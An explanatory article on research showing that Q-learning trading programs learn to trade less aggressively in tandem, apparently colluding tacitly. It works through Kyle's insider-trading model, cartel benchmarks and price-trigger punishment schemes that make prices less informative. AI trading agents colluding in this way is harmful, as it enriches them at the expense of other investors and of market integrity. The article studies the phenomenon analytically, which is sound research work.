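# Tacit coordination among AI informed traders and the loss of information from prices

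## How private information reaches prices, and how trading algorithms learn

Tacit coordination among informed traders occurs when several traders with private information about an asset's value each trade less aggressively than they would under competition, without agreeing to do so or communicating. Their trades then move the price less towards the asset's value, so together they earn more, and everyone who relies on the price learns less from it. Economists have studied such coordination among people and firms for decades. A newer question is whether it also arises among programs that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a strategy by trial and error. The central study, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports simulations in which such programs, each trading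 for its own profit, learned to trade less aggressively although nobody had programmed them to.

Dou and colleagues built their simulated market on a 1985 model of insider trading and gave their traders a learning algorithm called Q-learning. Both the model and the algorithm are simple enough to work through by hand.

### A market with one informed speculator

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, described a market for a single asset, which in its simplest version has one round of trade. Everyone knows that the asset's value v is normally distributed with mean v̄ and standard deviation σv. One trader, the informed speculator, then learns v exactly. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the value, such as needing cash or rebalancing a portfolio. Their total order u is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σu, called the noise trading risk. A dealer,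 the market maker, sets the price and takes the other side of everyone else's orders.

The speculator first picks an order x (positive to buy, negative to sell), knowing v but neither u nor the price. The noise traders' orders, which total u, arrive at the same time. The market maker then sees only the sum y = x + u, sets one price p for everybody and fills the imbalance. The speculator's profit is (v − p)x. The market maker cannot tell whether a large sum means that the speculator has good news or that the noise traders happened to be buying.

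Kyle assumes that the price equals the market maker's best estimate of v given total orders. The justification is that if two or more dealers see the same orders and compete for the business, they bid away any expected profit. The market maker then loses money to the speculator on average and recovers it from the noise traders.

To solve the model, guess that the price is a straight line in total orders:

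p = v̄ + λy

The slope λ is the price impact, the distance the price moves for each unit of net orders. Since the noise traders' orders average zero, a speculator who orders x expects to pay v̄ + λx and to earn (v − v̄ − λx)x. One more unit brings in the margin on that unit but raises the price of all the others. The two effects balance at

x = (v − v̄)/(2λ)

so the speculator trades in proportion to the news, with an intensity χ = 1/(2λ). Now take the market maker's side. Total orders are χ(v − v̄) + u, and with normal distributions the best estimate of v from y is a regression line, whose slope is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y:

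λ = χσv² / (χ²σv² + σu²)

That leaves two equations in two unknowns, and they give

χ = σu/σv and λ = σv/(2σu)

The assumption of a straight line is therefore self-consistent. Kyle showed that no other pair of straight lines works. *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) proves that no equilibrium of any other shape exists either, so only one price impact is possible in equilibrium.

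Suppose an asset is worth $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Price impact is then half a cent per share, so a net order of 1,000 shares moves the price by $5. A speculator who learns that the asset is worth $110 buys 1,000 shares, expects to pay $105 per share and expects to earn $5,000. Buying 1,500 shares would raise the expected price to $107.50 and cut the expected profit to $3,750. Buying 2,000 would raise the expected price to $110 and cut the expected profit to zero.

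An informed speculator holds back even without rivals, because the speculator's own orders move the price toward the private information, which is worth money only until the price reflects it. Kyle also rules out a deal in which the speculator promises the market maker to trade very little in return for a price that responds less to orders. Trading is anonymous, and the speculator would gain by breaking the promise.

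The price reveals exactly half of the private information, measured by variance. The variance of the value is σv² before trade and σv²/2 for someone who has seen the price. This is because, at χ = σu/σv, the speculator's orders vary as much as the noise traders' orders, so total orders are half signal and half noise. In the example, the standard deviation of the value drops from $10 to about $7.07.

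The amount of noise trading does not affect how much of the speculator's information the price reveals. If noise trading risk doubles, the speculator doubles the order, price impact halves, and the price still reveals half of the information. The speculator's average profit, σuσv/2, doubles because noise trades help hide the order. The lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* conclude that inside information earns more in a widely held and frequently traded stock. Kyle points out that if the speculator were risk-averse, the amount of noise trading would affect how much the price reveals.

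### Why rivals with the same information hold back less

Suppose a second speculator also learns v, and price impact stays fixed at half a cent for now. The two could split the single speculator's order and buy 500 shares each. The expected price would still be $105, and each would expect to earn $2,500. But each now has a reason to buy more, because a speculator who adds shares raises the price both pay but bears the added cost only on their own shares. If one buys 500 shares, the other's most profitable order is 750.

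| Shares bought by A and B | Expected price | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | $105.00 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 750 and 500 | $106.25 | $2,813 | $1,875 |
| 667 and 667 | $106.67 | $2,222 | $2,222 |

In the last row, neither speculator can gain by changing only its own order, but both do worse than when each orders 500. With I speculators, the corresponding order for each is (v − v̄)/[(I + 1)λ], which Dou and colleagues use as a benchmark. The arithmetic is the same as in Cournot's model of competing producers. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2017) note in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* that trading against a fixed price line is the same problem as choosing output against a fixed demand curve.

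In Kyle's market, the market maker knows how many speculators there are and adjusts the price line accordingly. Putting their larger total order into the regression equation shows that together they move the price, on average, a share I/(I + 1) of the way from v̄ to v, and remove the same share of the variance. That share is half for one speculator, two thirds for two and 91% for ten. Their combined profit, √I/(I + 1) times σuσv, falls as their number grows, from $5,000 for one speculator in the example to about $4,710 for two and $2,870 for ten.

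So if two speculators traded as a single trader would, the price would reveal half of what they know, instead of the two thirds it would reveal if they competed. That difference is the simplest example of the loss of information from prices.

The contrast between one informed trader and several grows with more rounds of trading. In Kyle's model, a single speculator with a whole day to trade reveals the information gradually, and the price reflects all of it only at the close. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, let several traders with the same information compete over many rounds and found that most of it comes out very quickly. As the rounds get closer together, it comes out at once. In *Continuous-time trading with multiple insiders and price impact* (2026), a trader who expects a rival to receive the same signal trades harder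 before that happens, so the information reaches the price sooner.

All of these results assume that each trader calculates the best response to the others and plays it, but a program that learns from its own profits does not make this calculation.

### How Q-learning works

Kyle's speculator knows σv, σu and how the market maker reasons, but a Q-learning program has none of this information. Its designer gives it a list of states, which are the situations it can distinguish, and a list of actions. It keeps a table with one number for each state-action pair. The number Q(s, x) estimates the profit from taking action x in state s now, plus the discounted profits from choosing the best action in every later period.

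In the main experiments of Dou and colleagues, a state consists of last period's price and asset value, plus the current asset value, and an action is an order size. With 31 price levels, ten possible asset values and 15 order sizes, each program's table has 46,500 entries (31 × 10 × 10 × 15).

Each period the program finds its current state s in the table, takes an action x, collects a profit π and sees which state s′ comes next. It then revises a single entry:

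new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × best Q in state s′]

The term in brackets is the newest evidence about what x is worth in s. It adds the profit just made to the discounted value of the new state s′, which the program estimates as the highest entry for s′ in its table. The discount factor ρ, 0.95 in these experiments, sets how much next period's money counts today. The forgetting rate α, which other authors call the learning rate, sets how much weight the new evidence gets against everything learned before.

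Suppose an entry is 100, the value of a steady profit of 5 per period at a discount factor of 0.95, since 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. If the action earns 8 this time and the best entry in the next state is also 100, the new evidence is 8 + 0.95 × 100 = 103. With the forgetting rate α at 0.01, the baseline of Dou and colleagues, the entry becomes 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 103 = 100.03. If noise traders instead happen to buy alongside the program and push the price above the asset's value, so that the program loses 30, the new evidence is −30 + 95 = 65 and the entry falls to 99.65. With α at 0.25, the same loss would lower the entry to 91.25.

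A low forgetting rate therefore averages out luck but slows learning. At a rate of 0.01, an old estimate keeps half its weight after 69 updates of the same entry, while at 0.25 it loses more than half after three. Dou and colleagues say that a forgetting rate not close to zero weakens the law of large numbers, because the estimate then depends on only a few recent draws.

The term for the next state lets the program learn that an order that is profitable today can still be a mistake because of the situation it leads to. Since last period's price is part of the state, a program can in principle learn that a sharp price move tends to come before periods of low profit. Simpler methods that track only the average profit of each action, without states, cannot learn this.

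The program also needs a rule for picking actions. Exploitation means choosing the action with the highest entry. If the program only exploited, its entries for neglected actions would stay the same even if those actions had become better, because an entry changes only when the program takes that action in that state. So with some probability ε the program explores, picking an action at random. Exploration costs money and makes the market noisier for everyone else, so designers usually let ε shrink towards zero over time. Dou and colleagues start it at one, so that the first trades are random, and reduce it so slowly that by the paper's formula a program still explores half the time after roughly 14 million periods. Once exploration has died away, the entries for unused actions stop changing.

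### What changes when several programs learn at once

An environment is stable if the same action in the same state always leads to the same odds of each profit and each next state. If a single program learning in a stable environment keeps trying every action in every state, and the weight on new evidence shrinks at a suitable rate, its table is mathematically guaranteed to converge to the true values, and the program ends up with the best possible strategy.

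That condition fails when two programs trade in the same market. The order of 750 shares earns $2,813 on average while the rival buys 500, but $1,875 once the rival also buys 750. The program has only one entry for this order in a given state, and the correct value of that entry depends on what the rival is doing. The rival is also revising its own table, partly in response to the first program's trades, so the values each program is trying to estimate keep changing. The rival's random exploration adds more noise, and in the simulations of Dou and colleagues the market maker also keeps re-estimating the price line from recent data.

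Goldstein argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that studying each algorithm in isolation cannot be enough when other algorithms make up its environment. There is no general theorem on where such a group ends up, or whether it settles at all. Dou and colleagues also keep the forgetting rate constant, and that alone means the standard guarantee does not apply. They defend this choice by arguing that real applications often do the same.

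The remaining option is to run the programs many times and see whether they settle. If they do, the researcher can check whether each program's strategy is a good reply to the others'. It may not be, because a table can stop changing even when some of its entries are wrong, if the program no longer takes the actions those entries are for.

### From shop prices to securities

Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors restrain themselves together, without agreement or communication, and earn more than competition would allow. In the table of orders above, two speculators would fit this definition if each kept buying 500 shares, even though either could earn more this period by buying 750. Economists disagree about whether the term also requires a threat of punishment. Dou and colleagues use "AI collusion" for when self-interested learning algorithms reach such an outcome independently,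 without anyone having programmed them to collude.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found tacit coordination among programs that set prices for goods. Two Q-learning sellers, each able to see both prices from the previous period, ended up with 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. With three sellers the share was 64%, and with four 56%. When the researchers forced one of two sellers to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Sellers without memory, which could not punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive level. The main weakness is slow learning, since the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle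 at a typical setting.

This result cannot be applied directly to trading, because the sellers saw each other's prices exactly. They still did when Calvano and colleagues added random swings in demand, which lowered the profit share only to 80% or, with larger swings, 70%. A speculator cannot see rivals' orders and sees only the market price, which noise traders also move. In the worked example, a rival who switches from 500 shares to 750 shifts the price by $1.25, while the noise traders shift it by $5 in an ordinary period. A punishment scheme needs some way to distinguish a rival's effect on the price from that of the noise traders.

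The other difference is who sets the price. The sellers faced customers whose demand followed a fixed formula, however the sellers behaved. A market maker sets the price by inferring information from the order flow, and the correct inference depends on how aggressively the speculators trade. If two speculators begin to hold back together, each share ordered conveys a different amount of information, and the market maker adjusts the price line in response. In the example, price impact rises from 0.47 to 0.50 cents per share.

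## The simulated market and its competitive and cartel benchmarks

Dou and colleagues keep the basic structure of Kyle's market but change it in three ways. The same two or more informed speculators trade in every period. Another group of investors trades on the price alone. The market maker dislikes holding inventory, so the price need not equal the best estimate of the asset's value. These changes determine how much the speculators gain when they all trade less, and whether the price line shifts as a result.

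Goldstein described the study as a working paper in 2026, when no journal had yet published it. Dou and colleagues report that the *American Economic Review* invited them to submit a revised version in July 2025.

### Who trades, and what they know

In each period the traders deal in a new asset, which pays its value v at the end of the period and then expires. Dou and colleagues set both the mean v̄ and the standard deviation σv of this value to one. Values are independent across periods, so the last asset's price and value don't help predict the value of the next. Every speculator knows v exactly before trading, but not what the other speculators will do. They can use their knowledge of v only in that period, because the asset then expires. The only link between periods is that the same speculators trade in each one, so what one of them does today can affect how the others trade tomorrow.

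Noise traders play the same part as in Kyle's model. The newcomers are the information-insensitive investors, whose total order is

z = −ξ(p − v̄)

They treat the average value as the fair price, so they buy below it and sell above it. ξ measures how strongly they respond. At ξ = 500, they sell 50 units when the price is 0.1 above the average. They don't consider whether the price is high because another trader has good news. Dou and colleagues take this demand curve from a 2001 model by Albert Kyle and Wei Xiong, and point out that a rational investor who does not try to learn from prices could choose it.

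Their example is the market for options and futures close to expiry, where v is the contract's final payoff. The informed speculators are quantitative hedge funds and proprietary trading firms. At these firms, a research team predicts the payoff, sometimes by applying machine learning to public data that most investors cannot exploit, and an execution team turns the prediction into orders. The learning programs in the simulations do the execution team's job, starting from a prediction that is always correct.

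The information-insensitive investors are retail traders who follow price charts, as well as pension funds, insurers and mutual funds that buy contracts as a hedge, hold them to expiry and buy more when the hedge is cheap. Noise traders include people who act on sentiment or rumours. A March 2025 draft by Dou and colleagues named Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Optiver among its examples of market makers. The model matches options only loosely, because an option's payoff cannot fall below zero, while a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of one gives a negative value about 16% of the time.

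### How the market maker sets the price

The market maker sees the total order y from speculators and noise traders, and knows how much the information-insensitive investors would buy or sell at any price. It has to absorb whatever is left over, y + z. Given y, it picks the price that minimises the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

The first term is the cost of holding a large position, long or short. The second is the cost of a price far from the asset's value, and θ is its weight. Dou and colleagues use θ as shorthand for whatever a dealer gains from accurate prices, such as more business. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the pricing rule:

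p = [ξy + ξ²v̄ + θE(v|y)] / (ξ² + θ)

Here E(v|y) is the best estimate of the value given total orders, which is the price Kyle's market maker would set. The rule is easier to read as a weighted average of two prices:

p = w(v̄ + y/ξ) + (1 − w)E(v|y), where w = ξ²/(ξ² + θ)

At the price v̄ + y/ξ, the information-insensitive investors take the other side of every order and the market maker holds nothing. As ξ grows, w approaches one and the price approaches this market-clearing level. As ξ falls to zero, so does w, and the price becomes Kyle's efficient price. Since both components are straight lines in y, the result is again p = v̄ + λy, with price impact

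λ = (ξ + θγ)/(ξ² + θ)

where γ is the slope of the line that predicts v from y.

In the main experiments ξ is 500 and θ is 0.1. Kyle's price then gets a weight of less than one part in two million, and price impact is practically 1/500, or 0.002.

In this trade-off, inventory matters far more than pricing error. Suppose there is almost no noise trading, and two competing speculators know that the asset is worth one unit more than average. Together they buy 333 units. A market maker who knows how they trade can infer the value almost exactly from that order, and in Kyle's market would set the price one unit above average. Here, a price that high would make the information-insensitive investors sell 500 units, and the market maker would have to buy the extra 167, at an inventory cost of 167², or about 28,000. At a price 0.667 above average, the investors sell the same 333 units that the speculators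 buy, so the market maker takes on no inventory, and the penalty for the pricing error is only 0.1 × 0.333², or about 0.01. The market maker therefore sets the price about 0.667 above average, despite knowing almost exactly that the asset is worth one unit above average.

The price line therefore hardly depends on how the speculators behave, whereas Kyle's grows steeper when they jointly hold back. Dou and colleagues present an adaptive price line as a main difference between their market and earlier studies of shop prices, but at these parameter values the line stays at v̄ + y/500 whatever the speculators do. They noted in a July 2024 draft that setting θ to zero did not change their results.

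The same arithmetic applies to the experiments with ξ = 5, which Dou and colleagues describe as a setting where market makers prioritize price discovery. With θ at 0.1, their formula still gives Kyle's price a weight of only 0.4%. The two prices would have equal weight at a ξ of about 0.32. The main change at ξ = 5 is in price impact, which is a hundred times larger, at about 0.2.

### What competing speculators and a cartel would do

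In the competitive benchmark, each speculator maximises its own profit in the current period and takes the others' orders as given. If the others order X in total, a speculator who orders x expects to earn

[v − v̄ − λ(x + X)]x

This is highest at x = (v − v̄ − λX)/(2λ). Since all I speculators are alike, X equals (I − 1)x, and solving for x gives the competitive order:

xN = (v − v̄)/[(I + 1)λ]

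In the cartel benchmark, the speculators choose their combined order as a single trader would and split it equally. The combined order earns the most at (v − v̄)/(2λ), so each speculator's share is

xM = (v − v̄)/(2Iλ)

Now take two speculators, a price impact of 0.002 and an asset worth 2, one unit above its average of 1. The equations give these orders, prices and profits:

| | Order of each speculator | Expected price | Expected profit of each |
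|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 166.7 | 1.667 | 55.6 |
| Cartel benchmark | 125 | 1.500 | 62.5 |
| One speculator leaves the cartel | 187.5 and 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

The cartel orders a quarter less than the competitors and earns an eighth more. A speculator who leaves the cartel while the other stays earns 7.8 more for one period and reduces the other's profit by 15.6.

Dou and colleagues call an equilibrium collusive if the speculators together earn more than in the competitive benchmark and each could profit in the short run from a deviation that would hurt the others. Their definition is based on behaviour and leaves out intent, which legal definitions usually emphasise.

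Speculators gain more from coordinating here than in Kyle's market because the price line is almost fixed. In Kyle's market, two speculators who trade like a single monopolist earn only about 6% more in total than two who compete. With a completely fixed price line, they earn 12.5% more.

To place the programs' profits between the two benchmarks, Dou and colleagues use the same kind of index as Calvano and colleagues did for shop prices:

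Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit the programs earn, πN the competitive profit and πM the profit of a perfect cartel. The programs earn the competitive profit at Δ = 0 and the cartel profit at Δ = 1. With low noise trading risk, the average Δ in the simulations was about 0.75. In the worked example, this gives a profit of 55.6 + 0.75 × 6.9, or 60.8, which is about 9% more than under competition and close to the "about 10%" that Dou and colleagues report.

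Their profit figures are another check. The simulations use ten possible asset values, whose standard deviation is 0.938 instead of one. Over these values, the equations give an average profit of 48.9 under competition, 55.0 for the cartel and 53.5 at a Δ of 0.75. Dou and colleagues report an average of about 54.

Δ can be high even when speculators cut their orders only partway to the cartel level. When price impact is fixed and all speculators order the same amount, Δ equals 1 − d², where d is the distance between their order and the cartel order, as a fraction of the gap between the cartel and competitive orders. Halfway between the two, d is 0.5 and Δ is already 0.75. In the example, each speculator then orders about 146 units, compared with 125 in the cartel and 167 under competition. The first cuts from the competitive order bring most of the extra profit because joint profit is nearly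 flat around the cartel order.

The profit gain that a given Δ represents also depends on the number of speculators. With I speculators and a fixed price line, the cartel's profit is (I + 1)²/(4I) times the competitive profit. The cartel thus earns 12.5% more than the competitive profit with two speculators, 33% more with three and 178% more with nine, the largest number that Dou and colleagues simulate. A Δ of 0.75 would mean 9% more profit than under competition with two speculators, but 133% more with nine.

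### How the simulations run

In the experiments, Q-learning programs take the speculators' place. Neither the programs nor the market maker is given the number of speculators, the noise trading risk or ξ. Each program receives the current asset's value and the previous asset's price and value. The previous asset has expired, so its price and value are useful only as a clue to how the speculators traded. The programs need both numbers because a price of 1.5 means something different when the value was 2 than when it was 1.5. Dou and colleagues kept the programs' memory this short to make coordination hard to learn. When they added past orders or a longer history of prices and values, the programs coordinated more and earned more.

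Every period follows the same sequence. Each program independently chooses whether to explore or exploit, then submits its order. The noise traders submit a random order. The market maker sets the price, the information-insensitive investors respond to it, and the programs collect their profits. Then the next asset's value appears, and each program updates its table.

The market maker also learns, but by ordinary statistics. Each period, it fits two straight lines to the last 10,000 periods of data. One relates the information-insensitive investors' orders to the price and gives an estimate of ξ. The other relates the asset's value to total orders and gives an estimate of γ. The market maker then puts both estimates into the formula for λ. The first regression is easy because those investors follow their demand curve exactly, and at ξ = 500 the second has almost no effect on the price. Dou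 and colleagues found that a longer data window did not change the results, and that they still held when the market maker also used Q-learning.

To fit the programs' tables, Dou and colleagues replace the continuous quantities with grids. The ten asset values are equally likely and run from 1.645 standard deviations below the average to 1.645 above. For each value, a program can choose among 15 evenly spaced orders, which extend below the cartel order and above the competitive order by a tenth of the gap between the two. In the worked example, they run from about 121 to 171 units. The most profitable order against a rival who stays at 125 is 187.5, which is outside this range, but the largest available order would earn nearly as much, 69.8 instead of 70.3. The price grid has 31 levels, enough that a one-step change in one program's order should show up in the recorded price if nothing else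 changes.

Two programs that picked orders at random from the list would score a Δ of about 0.68 by the model's equations, because most of the available orders lie between the two benchmarks. A high Δ alone is therefore weak evidence that the programs have learned restraint. Stronger evidence comes from what they do after they stop exploring, and from how they react if one of them departs from its usual order.

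Dou and colleagues fill the starting tables with the discounted profit each order would earn against rivals who choose at random, with no noise trading. These values do not favor restrained trading. In the worked example, the largest order starts with the highest value, about 1,253, compared with about 1,128 for the smallest. Using other starting values made little difference.

Dou and colleagues chose the discount factor of 0.95 to represent frequent trading. The probability of exploring declines separately for each asset value as that value recurs. Over a whole run, a program tries each of the 15 orders about 1.33 million times through exploration alone. This averages about 430 random trials per table entry across the 3,100 situations the program can distinguish, though some situations come up far more often than others.

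The two main experiments differ only in noise trading risk, which is 0.1 in the low-noise market and 100 in the high-noise market. In the worked example, a program that switches from the cartel order to its largest order moves the price by about 0.09. A typical noise order moves the price by 0.0002 in the low-noise market and by 0.2 in the high-noise market. One past price therefore contains a great deal of information about the speculators' orders in the low-noise market and very little in the high-noise market.

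Each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions, which start from randomly chosen situations. A session counts as converged once every program's preferred order in every situation has stayed the same for one million periods in a row. Dou and colleagues run every session until it converges, which takes at least about 20 million periods. This test for convergence applies only to the programs' choices. With a constant forgetting rate, the numbers behind those choices keep moving a little with every new profit or loss, even after the choices have settled.

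## When price triggers can hold traders back in theory

In the cartel benchmark, either speculator could earn more today, at the other's expense, by cheating. In the worked example, the most profitable way to cheat is to order 187.5 units instead of 125. If the two traded together only once, neither would have a reason not to cheat. But they trade in every period, so the prospect of lower profits later can deter them, provided that cheating has a visible effect.

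### A trigger for firms that cannot see each other

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how rivals can restrain each other when their actions are hidden. In their model, firms choose how much of the same product to produce. They don't see each other's output, only the market price, which also depends on random demand. A low price can therefore mean either that a rival has overproduced or that demand was low.

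The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. Overproducing raises a firm's profit today but also raises the chance of a price war. In equilibrium, these two effects balance at the restricted output.

No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it, so they all understand that a low price reflects weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences. During the price war, no firm can gain by cutting its output alone, since each is already making its best response to the others. Coordination therefore involves recurring price wars that reduce the firms' profits. Green and Porter argued that price wars, which economists had often read as a sign that a cartel was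 falling apart, can equally be a sign that one is working. In an example that roughly matches Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

### Price thresholds for traders

Dou and colleagues apply the same idea to fully rational speculators. In the gentle regime, each speculator orders less than in the competitive benchmark. In the punishment regime, all of them place the competitive order. What moves them from one to the other is a price that has gone further in the direction of the news than restrained trading would explain. If the asset is worth more than average, punishment can start when

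p > E(p|v) + λσuω

and if it is worth less than average, when

p < E(p|v) − λσuω

Here E(p|v) is the price the speculators expect when everyone holds back, and λσu is the size of a typical price move caused by noise traders. The number ω sets how many such moves the speculators tolerate, so a lower ω means a tighter threshold. Only one threshold applies at a time. When the news is good, a speculator who cheats buys too much and pushes the price up, so only an unusually high price suggests cheating.

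If the price goes beyond the threshold, the speculators switch to punishment in the next period with probability η. They continue punishing with the same probability in each further period, for at most T periods.

The speculators can use thresholds that depend on v because they all know v exactly. If each had a slightly different estimate, a price beyond the threshold could also mean that a rival had received stronger news.

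A single price cut-off is the best available test for deterring any one given way of cheating. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved this for firms whose prices contain normally distributed noise. More extreme prices are stronger evidence of cheating, so the best test punishes them with full force and ignores the rest. Dou and colleagues build on this proof and put an upper limit on ω. With ω at 8, noise alone would push the price past the cut-off less than once in 10¹⁵ periods, and they argue that a test that so rarely raises a false alarm is too weak to deter cheating.

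### How much punishment it takes

The market's equations determine how large the punishment must be. In a simplified example, the price impact is still 0.002, every asset is worth either one unit more or one unit less than average, and cheating always triggers punishment.

A speculator can gain at most 7.8 today by cheating. In each period of punishment, a speculator earns 55.6 instead of 62.5, a loss of 6.9. At a discount factor of 0.95, one period of punishment costs 6.6 in present value, which is too little to deter cheating. Two periods cost 12.9, which is enough. If the speculators punish only with probability η, a two-period punishment still deters cheating if η is at least about 0.71.

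Speculators are more tempted to cheat when news is large, because the gain from cheating grows with the square of the distance between v and its average, while the punishment comes later, on assets with ordinary news. At the most extreme of the ten asset values in the simulations, 1.645 units from average, deterring a cheat takes four periods of punishment instead of two, which is still mild. If the speculators never returned to restraint after a cheat, any discount factor above about 0.53 would be enough to deter the most profitable cheat on ordinary news.

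So with perfect detection, rational speculators with a discount factor of 0.95 can easily sustain the cartel order and never have to carry out the punishment.

### What noise does to the threat

The best cheat adds 62.5 units to total orders and moves the price by 0.125. In the low-noise market, where noise trading risk is 0.1, that move is 625 standard deviations of the noise in the price. In the high-noise market, where noise trading risk is 100, the same move is only about 0.6 standard deviations, and the price often moves that much when nobody is cheating.

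Noise matters in two ways: some cheats escape, and some punishments hit speculators who did nothing wrong. Let F be the probability of a false alarm in a gentle period, and c the profit that restraint adds per period compared with competition. With η at one, the value W of being in the gentle regime, over and above permanent competition, satisfies

W = c + ρ(1 − F)W + ρ^(T+1) F W

The last term is there because after a false alarm the speculators go back to restraint only when T periods of punishment are over. Solving for W gives

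W = c / [1 − ρ + (ρ − ρ^(T+1))F]

which has the same form as Green and Porter's expression for a firm's value. Triggering a punishment costs a speculator (ρ − ρ^(T+1))W. If a larger order raises the probability of punishment from F to F′, the scheme deters it only when the gain is no greater than

(F′ − F)(ρ − ρ^(T+1))W

In the low-noise market this condition is easy to meet. Even with two periods of punishment, the speculators can set the threshold about 3.3 standard deviations above the expected price. Noise alone then triggers punishment about once in 1,800 periods, and the speculators keep almost all of the cartel profit.

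In the high-noise market, even permanent punishment is too weak to deter cheating. The threshold that comes closest to deterring the best cheat is about 1.45 standard deviations from the cartel's expected price. For an asset worth 2, the expected price is 1.50 and the threshold is 1.79. Noise alone pushes the price past the threshold in 7.4% of periods, and the best cheat raises this to 20.5%. Because false alarms are so common, the gentle regime rarely lasts long, so losing it for good costs only 55. Cheating therefore adds 7.2 in expected punishment, slightly less than the 7.8 it gains.

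Small cheats are much harder to deter. The first extra unit above the cartel order earns about 0.25, twice the average over all 62.5 extra units, because each further unit raises the price of everything the speculator buys. The probability of punishment rises slowly at first, because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution, and then faster as the order grows. With the threshold at 1.79, the first extra unit adds only about 0.08 in expected punishment, less than a third of what it earns. Both speculators would therefore gradually raise their orders above 125 units, even if neither ever ordered 187.5.

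The speculators could try a more modest scheme, with orders closer to the competitive 166.7. Each would then gain less from cheating, but would also lose less when punished. With permanent punishment, a discount factor of 0.95 and the best choice of threshold, they can sustain the full cartel order up to a noise trading risk of about 32. Beyond about 64, they can't sustain any restraint. The low-noise experiment is far below these limits and the high-noise experiment is above both.

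### Two ways for triggers to fail

Dou and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 3.1. Holding everything else constant, speculators cannot sustain restraint through price triggers if noise trading risk σu is large, or if the information-insensitive investors' response ξ is small relative to θ, the market maker's weight on accurate prices. The proposition gives no numerical limits, so the figures above are one illustration of what "large" means for σu.

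Price triggers fail when ξ is small because the price is then close to the one in Kyle's market. Speculators in that market keep their orders small compared with the noise, since trading heavily would reveal their information. The noise that hides these orders from the market maker also makes them hard for rivals to detect.

In Kyle's model, when an asset's value is one standard deviation above its average, two speculators who split the monopoly order each buy half of σu. A speculator who cheats does best by buying three quarters of σu. The extra quarter moves the price by a quarter of the standard deviation of the price moves caused by noise trading, whatever the size of σu. If noise trading falls by half, the speculators halve their orders, and a cheat is as hard to see as before. In the market with many information-insensitive investors, by contrast, less noise makes every cheat easier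 to see.

Traders also have less to lose if coordination ends, because restraint adds only about half as much to joint profit in Kyle's market as it does when the price line is fixed. At a discount factor of 0.95, the strongest threat of a return to competition offsets only about a seventh of the temptation to cheat, even when traders hold back only very slightly.

This argument holds for a market like Kyle's, but it does not cover the ξ = 5 setting that Dou and colleagues use to represent such a market. In that setting, the price line still hardly responds to how the speculators trade, but price impact is a hundred times larger. Speculators therefore order about a hundredth as much, so a given amount of noise trading hides their orders better. The limits on noise trading risk fall by a factor of a hundred, to about 0.32 for the full cartel order and 0.64 for any restraint at all.

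| Market | Best cheat, in standard deviations of noise | Most restraint that triggers can sustain at ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| ξ = 500, σu = 0.1 | 625 | Full cartel order |
| ξ = 500, σu = 100 | 0.6 | None |
| ξ = 5, σu = 0.1 | 6 | Full cartel order |
| ξ = 5, σu = 100 | 0.006 | None |
| Kyle's market, any σu | 0.25 | None |

By Dou and colleagues' own pricing formula, rational speculators could sustain the full cartel at ξ = 5 when noise trading risk is 0.1 (third row), yet they treat price triggers as impossible in that market at any level of noise. If learning programs fail to use triggers there, the reason must be how they learn.

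### Patience, and the results for product markets

The amount of noise at which speculators can sustain restraint also depends on how patient they are. If the discount factor rises from 0.95 to above about 0.992, slight restraint becomes sustainable even at a noise trading risk of 100. Patient speculators value the gentle regime more, so they can place the threshold further out, where false alarms are rarer and a crossing is stronger evidence of cheating. In Kyle's market, patience does not help in practice, because the discount factor would have to be within one part in a billion billion of one to sustain restraint.

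Sannikov and Skrzypacz found the same effect of patience in product markets. If the time between decisions is fixed, two firms can get close to the full monopoly profit as their interest rate falls towards zero. Their main result is that collusion becomes impossible as the time between decisions shrinks to zero, provided that noisy information arrives continuously and the price depends only on total output, so that nobody can tell which firm cheated.

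This is surprising because faster reactions make cheating less profitable. But each decision then rests on a shorter stretch of prices, which contains more noise. To keep deterring cheating, the firms have to start price wars by mistake so often that the losses cancel everything they gained from restraint. Judging two periods together would be a better test, but it doesn't work if firms can change output between them. A firm that sees a high price in the first period knows that a price war has become unlikely, so it produces more in the second.

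Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the result holds even if the firms can punish each other by driving profits down to zero, take turns as the monopolist or pay each other. Their example is the cartel for lysine, an amino acid. Its members first tried and failed to keep to a target price. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, which gave them slower but much clearer information and showed who had cheated.

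Whether cooperation survives also depends on the type of news. In a 1991 paper, which Sannikov and Skrzypacz compare with their own, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce studied signals that arrive as sudden events. If the events are bad news, meaning they become more frequent when someone cheats, some cooperation can survive very frequent decisions, because the players punish only when an event occurs. If the events are good news, the players would have to punish when no event occurs. That is nearly always the case over a short interval, so cooperation collapses.

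Prices in the trading model resemble the continuous case. The noise is normally distributed, and the price depends on total orders, so speculators cannot tell from it which of them cheated. Dou and colleagues therefore present the failure at high noise as an application of this earlier work and the failure at low ξ as their own addition. The low-ξ failure has no equivalent in a product market, because customers do not try to infer a firm's private information from its output.

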